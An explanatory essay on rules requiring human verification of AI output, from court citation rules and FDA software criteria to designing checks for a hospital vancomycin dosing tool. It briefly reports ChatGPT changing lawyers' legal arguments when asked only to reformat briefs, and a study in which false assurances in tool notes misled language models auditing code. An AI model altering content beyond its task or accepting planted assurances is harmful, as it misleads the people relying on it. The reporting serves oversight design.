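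Connecticut judges now require filers to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Filers who don't could lose their case. Since 1 June 2026, according to LexBlog, New York lawyers have had to independently verify that their filings contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other false information, but they don't have to disclose that they used AI.

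The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from six western and central states, is the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind. The Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules* gives 1 January 2027 as the date on which its new rules take effect. As Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, explains, lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified the authorities and quotations in filings that use AI. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI, drawing on the court's published materials, lists what the filer must confirm:

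- every authority exists;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- the decisions really support the arguments for which the filing cites them.

The last item goes beyond the wording of Florida's rule, because a lawyer can accurately cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support.

The court was already punishing such errors. In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit (2025) ruled against a litigant named Moore and said it would otherwise have dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. Two months later it fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). According to InternetUA, the court's clerk acknowledged in September that lawyers already had to check their filings. Lawyers had used the same argument to defeat a similar proposal in the Fifth Circuit, which dropped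 it in 2024.

The Tenth Circuit's rule is still an improvement on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, because its list makes clear that someone has to look up the cases. The Fifth Circuit's form, quoted in Texas Lawbook, would have had lawyers certify that AI-generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". A lawyer could have signed that after reading a fluent brief and finding nothing odd in it.

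### Can a paralegal do the checking?

In the *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, one judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado accepts a review by "the filer or another human". The California Court of Appeal required more in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, decided in July 2026.

During breaks in another trial, a lawyer named Floyd used AI to add material to a brief, and the additions contained invented quotations. Floyd's office required a human to verify all AI output against primary sources. Floyd expected the paralegal to do this, but the paralegal thought Floyd already had. The court ordered Floyd to pay $1,500 and held that the plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had checked the output. The decision, as quoted in Reason, cites an earlier ruling that lawyers have a duty to read the authorities they cite and determine whether those authorities support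 the argument. The California State Bar's guidance also requires a lawyer to review AI output.

A paralegal can check whether a quotation exists just as well as a lawyer can, but deciding whether a case supports an argument takes legal judgement. The court wouldn't let Floyd delegate that decision.

The court also thought the quotations should have worried Floyd. They stated exactly the point Floyd wanted to make, and one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet Floyd hadn't found them when researching the same issue for the trial. So a lawyer may need to be more suspicious of an AI output when it is unusually helpful.

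Other courts have also held the lawyer responsible. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), a federal appeals court in April 2026 removed a defendant's appointed lawyer, who had used AI to draft the briefs, and refused to pay for the work. One issue was whether the lawyer had met Model Rule 5.3, which governs how lawyers supervise assistants who aren't lawyers.

### Why citations are an easy case

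A lawyer usually can't tell why a language model produced a particular citation but, as with the maze route, can easily check it without knowing. Searching a legal database takes a few minutes, doesn't rely on the model, and shows almost conclusively whether the case exists.

They are also easy to enforce, because the opposing lawyer and the judge can do the same lookup and prove the violation from the filing itself. Enforcement doesn't depend on the signer's state of mind, as it would under the AI Act's duty of awareness.

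Checking whether a case supports an argument takes longer than confirming that the case exists. If a brief cites 30 decisions, looking each one up might take three minutes, or an hour and a half in total. Reading each one for half an hour would take 15 hours. Neither check would reveal an important decision that the AI had left out, because both cover only the decisions the brief cites.

Some errors don't involve citations. *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (Read, 2026) describes lawyers who asked ChatGPT to remove repetition from two briefs for the Connecticut Supreme Court, format them and bring them within the word limit. ChatGPT also altered the legal arguments, and the lawyers didn't notice. A citation check could have missed these changes. To find them, the lawyers would have had to compare the new text with their own draft. Software can do this in seconds,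 but a rule about citations wouldn't have required it.

We can't yet tell whether the new rules work. Rabb reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks cases of invented citations, had counted more than 1,500 worldwide by June 2026. Henderson reports that Charlotin has found fewer this year and attributes the drop to greater awareness and better language models. Most of the rules are too recent to explain the drop, and the count includes only the invented citations that somebody caught.

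### When a doctor can't see the basis

US medical regulation contains the clearest rule about opacity. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. The software must satisfy four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
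- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, the FDA generally treated software that recommended one specific treatment as a device. Now it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The fourth condition still applies. To meet it, the maker should describe in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations, what data support it and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions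 is unlikely to qualify, because the professional has no time to consider the basis for its recommendations.

Suppose the vancomycin software meets the first three conditions. If it displays only "1,500 mg", it fails the fourth and is a medical device. If it also displays the weight, the kidney result and the dosing formula, it may escape device regulation. The reason for hiding the formula doesn't matter, whether the vendor wants to keep it secret or nobody could follow it.

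If the pharmacist has no way to review the basis of the dose, the rule puts the software's maker under device regulation, which usually means more evidence and oversight for riskier products. The rule doesn't require the pharmacist to check anything. Opacity therefore leads to more scrutiny of the system, not of each output. This is sensible, because a hidden formula is a reason to retest the software rather than to recalculate every dose twice. But device regulation doesn't guarantee good evidence, since few approved AI devices have a prospective study of how they perform after release.

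The law is based on the assumption that professionals who can see the basis of a recommendation won't rely on it too much, but the experiments with apartment prices and medical citations give reason to doubt that. The reasons a language model displays may also not be the real reasons for its recommendation. A program that displays its reasons could therefore avoid the FDA's scrutiny without getting effective scrutiny from its users.

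The FDA can regulate otherwise exempt software if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In deciding, it must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the information. This is one of the few provisions that require both stakes and opacity to be considered.

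### Independent validation in banks

Banks also rely on checking the system instead of each output. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The regulators expected banks to have each model validated by people who hadn't built it, didn't use it, and had enough knowledge and authority to force changes. The validators were to check whether the model's design made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what later happened.

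The guidance called for more thorough validation when a model was more complex or the stakes for the bank were higher. Vendors often refuse to show banks their code. In those cases, the guidance recommended relying more on varying the inputs to see how the output changed, and on comparing the model's results with those of other models.

In April 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with a new version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the principle that validation should match a model's risk, but leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's credit score but not a chatbot that summarises loan applications, although the bank must still manage the chatbot's risks under its general duties. The omission is awkward because the chatbot's workings may be much harder to follow than the score's.

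Validation can find errors that nobody could see in a single case, such as a model overestimating the risk of lending to self-employed people. But it won't reveal that someone typed an extra zero into one applicant's income. A loan officer can catch that by looking at a payslip, so a bank needs both kinds of check.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What someone must check | Who must check | Does it rise with stakes? | Does it rise with opacity? |
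|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | Use of a high-risk system | No particular output | People assigned to oversee it | Yes | Only through design duties |
| AI Act, two-person rule | A remote biometric match | The identification | At least two competent people | Covers one high-stakes use, with exceptions | No |
| Florida courts | Any filing | That authorities exist and citations are accurate | The signer | No | No |
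| Tenth Circuit | A filing that uses AI | Also that authorities support the argument | A human, with the filer certifying | No | No, though AI use triggers it |
| FDA test | Software that advises health professionals | Whether they can review the basis | The maker and the FDA | Partly | Yes |
| US bank guidance | Use of a model | The model's design and results | People independent of its builders and users | Yes | It changes the kind of test |

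None of these rules requires a person to check an individual output more thoroughly because its reasons are hidden. The law of negligence might.

### What counts as a reasonable check?

People can sue for negligence if someone's failure to take reasonable care harms them. US courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). This is the basic rule for when a check is worth doing, provided that P is the probability of the harm that the check would prevent.

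In the pharmacist example, how much checking is reasonable can depend on whether the software shows its reasons. At a loss of 10,000, the quick read was the best choice when the software showed its reasons, and recalculation was the best choice when it did not. Only reading the dose would therefore have been reasonable care in the first case but not in the second.

The formula can also reduce the duty to check. With a loss of 6,000, the pharmacist would have to read the AI's reasons for a dose if it gave them, but could use the dose unchecked if it didn't, because no check would then be worth its cost. A jury might find that hard to accept after a patient had been harmed.

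Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula fails when a system detects what people can't. If a hospital uses AI because it finds tumours doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its findings by looking at the scan. The burden of verification then approaches infinity, so either the formula gives no answer or nobody is negligent.

But only that one precaution is impossible. The doctor could still order a biopsy or repeat the scan later, and the hospital could test the system on its own past patients before using it. A court can still weigh the drawbacks of each of these precautions against the harm it prevents. When a doctor can't usefully check an output by looking at it, the more important question may be whether the hospital was careless in adopting the system.

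Htin's own proposals would shift responsibility in the same direction. Organisations would have to train staff for the system's failures and design the human's role around what people can do, for example by having a judge write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. If a system caused an unexplained harm, a court would presume that its developers were negligent unless they showed that they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

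Htin proposes that using a black box in a high-stakes setting without aids such as saliency maps should count as a breach of duty. This goes further than the evidence, because heatmaps of this kind didn't significantly help clinicians in Sarah Jabbour and colleagues' study. A court that required such aids could reward hospitals for buying a display that helps clinicians catch few errors.

A court judging a professional relies heavily on expert evidence about what competent colleagues would have done. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice only when it agrees with standard care. A doctor who follows unusual advice risks liability if it turns out to be wrong, but can defend rejecting it as normal practice even if it was right. The law may therefore encourage doctors to rely too little on AI at first, though the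 incentive will reverse if following the software becomes normal practice.

Victims may also be unable to show how an opaque system caused their injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, partly addresses this for claims against manufacturers. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that the product was likely defective, likely caused the harm, or both, the court must presume so. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

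Htin also warns that the human in charge can become a "liability sponge", blamed for a system they had no real chance of correcting. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. A pharmacist with six other patients waiting may be in a similar position. The hospital chose software that does not explain its outputs and decided how many pharmacists to employ, so it can often prevent a wrong dose more easily than the pharmacist can. If recalculation is part of reasonable care, the hospital has to give the pharmacist ten minutes to do it.

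## How could a verification rule for a high-stakes workflow be written?

Before software recommends a dose such as 1,500 mg, the hospital can decide whether anyone must check it, what to check it against, and who chooses the dose if the check gives a different one. One way to do this is to sort the software's outputs by their stakes and by how easily staff can check them, then assign an action to each combination.

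### Sorting the outputs

A single recommendation may need more than one kind of check. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose splitting an accountant's work into separate tasks wherever the test for accepting the result changes. Applying an approved formula to a bank's loans is one task, because a colleague can recompute the result. Adjusting that result when managers dispute the economic forecast is another, because it takes judgement. The vancomycin recommendation also combines a calculation, which the pharmacist can repeat, with a choice of target drug level, which the prescribing doctor has to justify.

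This sorting isn't always easy. When two people applied the accounting scheme to 20 invented cases, they agreed on the type of work in 18, but both placed the case clearly on one side in only 12. A hospital should therefore have specialists classify its outputs once, instead of asking every pharmacist to classify every dose.

The specialists could use a grid like this one:

| Harm if a wrong output gets through | One source settles it in a minute or two | It takes a recalculation | No useful test exists before someone acts |
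|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Check a sample | Check a smaller sample | Act, and watch the results |
| Serious | Check every output against the named source | Recalculate every output independently | Do not use, unless local tests show that errors are very rare |
| Grave or irreversible | Two checkers consult the source separately | Two checkers recalculate separately | Do not use |

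A suggestion to swap one mild antacid for another belongs in the top row. A warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin is serious but easy to check against the allergy record. The vancomycin dose belongs in the middle of the grid for most patients, but in the bottom row for someone whose only working kidney has begun to fail. The grid has no row or column for opacity, but if hidden reasons make an output slower or harder to check, the specialists move it to the right.

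The invented costs from the earlier example can help set the boundaries. Suppose the software shows the pharmacist the dosing formula and displays its inputs beside the latest readings. Acting without a check is then best for losses up to 3,000, comparing the inputs is best up to about 8,400, and recalculating is best above that. A real hospital would have only rough estimates of these figures, so it should choose the stronger check in doubtful cases where the harm is permanent.

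"Do not use" needs care too, because people may misread a missing output. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The researchers showed one group every AI prediction and withheld from the other group those that were likely to be wrong. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more patients who had the condition, perhaps because some took a missing prediction as reassurance. When the dosing software withholds a dose, the screen should therefore show a message that nobody has assessed the current dose and that the pharmacist must assess it.

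### Why the user shouldn't choose the tier

A pharmacist with six patients waiting has an incentive to treat a dose as routine, and may not notice when it isn't. So the hospital should set the verification tier using facts a computer can look up, such as the drug, the size of the dose change and the latest kidney result.

Those facts have to come from the pharmacy and laboratory systems. If the dosing software misread a kidney result and also supplied that result to the tiering system, one error would produce a dangerous dose and exempt it from the check.

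People can still work around a fixed tier. Suppose the hospital requires a recalculation for any increase of more than 25%. A busy pharmacist could raise the dose from 1,000 mg to 1,250 mg today and to 1,500 mg tomorrow, and neither step would exceed the limit. The hospital can close this loophole by measuring each change from the last recalculated dose. It can also count the changes that fall just below 25%, since a cluster there would suggest that people are avoiding the check. Moving a dose to a looser tier should require a colleague's agreement and a written reason.

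정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, a South Korean legal column, recommends a similar division for companies. Staff would check every item in documents that leave the company, support a decision or settle someone's legal rights, but only a sample of items in internal reference material. The column also recommends placing checks at the points where an error would cause harm, instead of putting a person into every step. On the ward, that point is when the pharmacist releases the dose.

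### A rule for the vancomycin dose

For the vancomycin software, the hospital might adopt this rule:

1. The pharmacy system flags every recommended dose that differs by more than 25% from the last dose a pharmacist recalculated.
2. The ward pharmacist obtains a newly measured weight, takes the latest kidney result directly from the laboratory system, and calculates a dose with the hospital's formula. The software's dose stays hidden until the pharmacist has entered this figure.
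3. If a wrong dose could destroy the patient's remaining kidney function, a second pharmacist repeats the calculation from a separate weighing, without seeing the first result.
4. If the calculated and recommended doses are within 10% of each other, the pharmacist releases the recommended dose.
5. If they differ by more, the pharmacist confirms the inputs and asks a colleague who has seen neither dose to calculate another. If the doses still disagree an hour before the next one is due, the prescribing doctor chooses between them and orders an early blood test.
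6. The system records every dose and input with its time, the names of the people who checked, and the reason for the final choice.

The fifth step doesn't assume the pharmacist's figure is correct, because the software may have used a pattern that the formula ignores. Huang, Xiao and Wang warn that people can anchor on their first estimate and defend their own mistake against good advice. A colleague who has seen neither dose avoids this problem because they have no earlier estimate to defend.

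Mandatory checks can turn into a formality. A pharmacist can tick a box marked "recalculated" in a second, while blank fields for weight and dose at least require entering two numbers. The fields only make skipping the work less convenient, since someone can still copy yesterday's weight. In a column, 정 argues that a system where a person merely presses "approve" can worsen a company's legal position, because the record proves that someone had the chance to check and didn't. 정 recommends recording which tool produced the output and from what prompt, who compared it with which source, what they changed or rejected, and who decided to use it.

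The checker also needs the power to act on the result, or they could be blamed for errors they had no power to prevent. The pharmacist must be able to hold a dose without a manager's permission, and the hospital must set aside ten minutes for each flagged dose. If it schedules only five and a wrong dose gets through, the hospital should be held responsible. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) applies this principle to Nolla Health, whose AI system prescribes acne treatments. The contract makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service, and the company's terms of use may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause.

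A check can also harm the patient by delaying treatment. At a loss of 10,000, the easier recalculation is worth 270 and comparing the inputs is worth 255. If the recalculation made the dose late and the delay caused the patient a loss of 100, its value would fall to 170, and the pharmacist should compare the inputs instead. The rule therefore sets a deadline and names someone to decide when the deadline arrives.

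Companies that want fewer checks argue that delay can also harm patients. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic, whose AI system handles prescription renewals in Utah, wrote that a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses and risk a stroke. The danger is real, but the company hasn't shown how often its system prevents it. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that the psychiatrist Brent Kious thinks the benefits of AI refills "may be overstated". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) pointed out that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A hospital that sets a deadline for checks has to estimate, for each drug, the harm from delay and the harm from renewing without an assessment.

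### What a second checker adds

Suppose two pharmacists each miss 20% of wrong doses. If their misses are unrelated, a wrong dose gets past both of them 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of errors look right to everyone, for example because both pharmacists rely on the same wrong weight in the patient's record. Each pharmacist still misses 20% of errors overall, which means missing all of the shared errors and one in nine of the rest. Together they miss

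0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9) × (1/9) ≈ 11%.

A third pharmacist would reduce this only to about 10.1%, and adding more pharmacists could not bring it below 10%. Weighing the patient would help more. If the new weight exposed all the shared errors, a single pharmacist would miss 10%, slightly fewer than two pharmacists who both trusted the record. Drug Topics (2026) gives a real example of such a check. When a patient asks to renew the blood pressure drug lisinopril, a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, which Doctronic's system can't do.

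Whether a second recalculation is worth paying for also depends on how often both pharmacists miss the same errors. Suppose a wrong dose would cause a loss of 400,000, and each recalculation costs 200 and misses 1% of errors. With one recalculation, the software's dose is worth 75. If a second pharmacist recalculates the doses that the first accepts, and their misses are independent, the value rises to 83. If the second pharmacist would also miss half of the errors that the first one misses, the value falls to −15, and the hospital would do better with only one pharmacist. The rule therefore requires a separate weighing, because without it the second pharmacist might catch few of the errors that the first one misses.

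Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence on what a second checker adds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers each examined without knowing the other's conclusion. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

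The second reading therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but it produced more than six false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with fewer than four for the first reading. That may be a good trade when the alternative is an undetected tumour, but it would be a poor one for an acne cream or an antacid. The study can't show how many cancers were missed because they looked normal to both readers, and the figures above show that such errors limit what any second reader can add.

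### Own answer first, or the software's?

A second reader's agreement may be weaker evidence when they can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed data from 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centres in England, where every disagreement went to arbitration by a further reading. If the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too when they could see that decision. Their agreement also meant that the case did not go to arbitration.

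Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 22.1% when the second reader couldn't see the first decision, compared with 20.6% when they could. These differences are modest, but hiding the decision required no extra staff.

Other research partly disagrees. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that readers who can't see each other's decisions recall more women and find more cancers. Arbitration may explain some of the difference between the findings, because the English centres sent every disputed case to arbitration, which can cancel unnecessary recalls. The same paper notes that British reporting systems let the second reader look up the first reader's result, and that European guidelines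 make no recommendation either way.

All of these readers were following colleagues. In the trial by Everett et al., where the other opinion came from AI, doctors who answered first scored no higher than doctors who saw the AI's answer first. So a hospital shouldn't expect the order of work by itself to produce better final doses. The stronger reason for having the pharmacist calculate first is that the pharmacist's figure is then independent of the software's, so a match is evidence that the dose is right. The hospital can also use the recorded figures to find out how often the pharmacist and the software were each wrong.

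Independence can also fail when the AI system is given the person's answer first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that clinicians can lead an AI system to better or worse advice. The paper includes instructions for a diagnostic assistant that must ask clinicians whether they want to share their own assessment before it begins its "independent analysis". If a clinician shares one, the analysis is no longer independent. The pharmacist should therefore not enter the calculated dose until the software has given its own.

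Calculating first takes time, so the hospital should require it only where the grid already calls for a recalculation. For less dangerous doses, the pharmacist can start from the software's screen, because the check only involves comparing the weight and kidney result shown there with the latest readings.

### When there aren't enough checkers

At ten minutes each, 90 recalculations take 15 hours of pharmacists' time a day. If the hospital extends the software to more wards and the number of flagged doses doubles, the recalculations will take 30 hours. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports on an economic model of this problem. In the model, AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, and companies under competitive pressure may release the work before anyone has checked it.

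The rule should therefore state what happens when time runs out. If pharmacists have only 15 hours for 180 flagged doses, they should recalculate the 90 where a change of dose is most urgent. For the other patients, they should ignore the software's recommendation and follow the hospital's ordinary procedure for reviewing doses. The hospital loses some of the benefit of the software, but it doesn't give anyone an unchecked dose. Without this instruction, the pharmacists would probably spend five minutes on each dose and record 180 recalculations.

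The hospital can free some time by dropping checks that catch very little, such as a quick read of every antacid recommendation. It can also delay extending the software until it has enough pharmacists. The researchers whose model Murray describes likewise advise companies to automate only as fast as they can trust the results.

The model's creators also expect a longer-term shortage of competent checkers, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves. They cite research that found employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has already fallen by about 16%. That doesn't prove anyone has become worse at checking. But a hospital that will need people who can check doses in ten years has some reason to let junior pharmacists calculate them by hand, and the recalculation tier gives them that practice.

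### Can a second AI system do the first check?

To save time, another AI system could check every dose and send only the suspicious ones to a pharmacist. This can work when the checking system has a narrow task and its own source of facts. PYMNTS cites Stanford research in which a customised AI system cut prescription near-misses at a pharmacy by about 33%, but only with tight limits on its task and human review when staff dispensed the drug. Without those conditions, broader AI models had error rates 50% to 400% higher than existing systems.

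The calculation for two pharmacists also applies to two AI systems. The systems may make the same mistakes because they read the same faulty record or because their developers used similar training data. Murray reports that the researchers call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" that can create false confidence when both systems make the same assumptions.

A checking system may also accept false information from the first system. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in computer code, using notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that the code included a safety check, and others contained a false alarm that one was missing. Across 16,572 audits, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy,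 and the models disputed them far more often.

The remedy that worked best was to verify each note against the code in a separate request, then show the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. A second model improved by about half as much, which could have been chance. Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first but failed when the researchers repeated the test on new code.

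The same percentages may not apply to drug doses. But the hospital can reasonably give the checking system the laboratory record instead of the dosing software's summary, and have that system check the weight, the kidney result and the formula separately. The checking system should never receive assurances such as "weight confirmed".

The pharmacist shouldn't see that a dose has passed, either. Suppose the second system and the pharmacist each catch 80% of errors independently, so together they miss 4%. If a label reading "passed by second system" relaxed the pharmacist so much that they caught only 22%, the rate at which the pathologists caught wrong predictions, the two together would miss 15.6%. The pharmacist alone would miss 20%, so the label would remove most of the second system's benefit.

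For serious and grave harms, it is safest to let the checking system add checks but never remove them. It can send a routine dose for recalculation, but it can't exempt a dose that the grid flags. For minor harms, it can choose most of the sample that pharmacists check, as long as they also check some of the doses it rated safe.

### Loosening the rule as a record builds up

If the software makes few mistakes for long enough, the hospital will want to check it less. Utah is trying a rule that reduces checks in stages for acne prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system examines photographs of an adult's face and prescribes treatment for mild or moderate acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the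 AI makes them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which would extend it to the 600th.

The state limited the harm the system could do before it loosened the checks. The system can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills. A doctor who finds a mistake a day later can usually stop a cream before it does lasting damage, so checking afterwards makes sense here, though it would make much less sense for the first dose of vancomycin.

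The stages can establish that serious errors aren't common. If physicians find none among the first 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The numbers are much less informative about rare harms:

| Patients in a row without a serious error | Highest error rate consistent with this record, at 95% confidence | Chance of such a record if 1 patient in 1,000 suffers a serious error |
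|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would therefore be more likely than not to pass the first two stages without seriously harming anyone. If it then treated 20,000 people, it would seriously harm about 20.

These limits also depend on the physicians noticing every serious error. If they noticed only half, finding none in 500 cases would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%. If they noticed 22%, the rate could be as high as 2.7%. Checking 500 patients also provides little evidence about an unusual group. If one patient in 200 had a skin condition that the system mistook for acne, the first 500 would include only two or three such patients.

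Nolla Health has more evidence than the pilot's first stages will provide. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company stated that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases is enough to detect fairly rare errors, if someone followed up the patients. But agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and clinicians who see a recommendation before forming their own view may agree too readily, as the second readers of mammograms did. Fadul is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the checks aren't independent of the company.

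The last stage is the hardest to judge without knowing the weekly sample size. Suppose the system treats 400 patients a week, makes a serious error with four of them, and a physician checks 20 at random. Each week, the physician has about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one of the four. On average, the physician would find the first error after five or six weeks, and by then the system would have made about 20 serious errors.

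Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged designs like this make human review occasional instead of continuous. The objection is serious for dangerous drugs, but occasional checks may be enough for acne creams if patients can easily report problems. Nolla Health's patients have weekly follow-ups, and the company must report monthly to the state on how many people it has treated and their outcomes.

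An earlier Utah pilot shows that a record can be hard to interpret even when physicians review every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months of Doctronic's renewals, which cover 191 common drugs. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

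That second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved. Some of those approvals may have been wrong. To find out, the company would have to send a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician who didn't know the first one's answer. The state has started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it was too early for firm conclusions.

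Doctronic's physicians also judged that the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it refused to renew, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune it to approve more. This might help patients, but the tuned system would approve some cases that the old one refused, and the old record contains no evidence of how well the tuned system would choose among them. A rule that requires less verification as experience with a system accumulates should require more again after a change like this.

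The number of cases reviewed should also depend on the stakes. Utah has moved in this direction with Legion Health, whose AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, clinicians review the first 250 requests before the renewal goes through and the next 1,000 afterwards, then audit random samples each month. Those numbers are more than twice the ones for acne.

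The hospital can calculate how many error-free doses it needs to see before it stops checking the vancomycin software. If a wrong dose causes a loss of 10,000, even the cheap comparison of inputs isn't worthwhile when fewer than 1.5% of doses are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%, the pharmacists would have to recalculate about 200 doses in a row without finding an error. At a loss of 100,000, the limit is 0.15%, and they would need about 2,000. The required number grows in proportion to the loss, so a number that is sensible for acne may be far too small for intensive care.

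If one dose were wrong, the first of these records would need to cover about 320 doses instead of 200. The hospital would also need a separate count for patients with failing kidneys. If they make up one patient in 20, 200 correct doses would include only about ten of theirs, far too few to justify checking their doses less.

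## How can an organisation tell whether its checks work?

To measure what share of wrong doses its pharmacists catch, a hospital has to test them on doses it knows to be wrong, or find out afterwards whether the doses they released were right. If the hospital requires recalculations, its records will show only that pharmacists entered a weight, a dose and their names. Even thousands of these records can't show how many wrong doses got through, because nobody knows which doses were wrong.

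### Signatures, override rates and review times

A signature doesn't show which checks the signer did, so staff can skip steps in a double-check and the form will still have two signatures. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff faced eight planted errors and hazards while giving an opioid in a simulation. They found or avoided a median of six, but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double-check. Only 48% checked the dose, the most commonly performed step.

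The override rate, the share of outputs that people reject, is just as ambiguous. Suppose the dosing software gets 50 of 1,000 doses wrong. One pharmacist rejects 40 doses, all of them wrong. Another also rejects 40, but only 10 of them are wrong. Both have an override rate of 4%, but the first caught 80% of the errors and the second caught 20%. A very low override rate may mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its outputs. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they properly assessed its outputs, because the law may treat their decisions as fully automated. Routine agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it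 doesn't prove that the reviewers missed anything.

Counting the errors that checkers report can also mislead. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. One group found 94 improper prescriptions among 39,798 (0.24%). Another group, working under a new system, found 400 among 39,810 (1.0%). If the two sets of prescriptions were equally good and all 400 were improper, the first group missed at least three-quarters of the improper prescriptions in its set. A manager who saw only the first group's results might have concluded that the software rarely made mistakes.

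When errors are rare, high accuracy is weak evidence that a check works. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists* reports that pharmacists who checked trays of hospital medicines were 99.52% accurate. But if 1% of the doses in a tray are wrong, someone who approves them all without looking is right about 99% of the time.

A long review time doesn't show that a check worked either. Johnson's participants took longer when the stakes were raised but did not become more accurate, and on a ward the recorded time includes interruptions, such as the pharmacist answering the phone.

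### False threats in airport baggage

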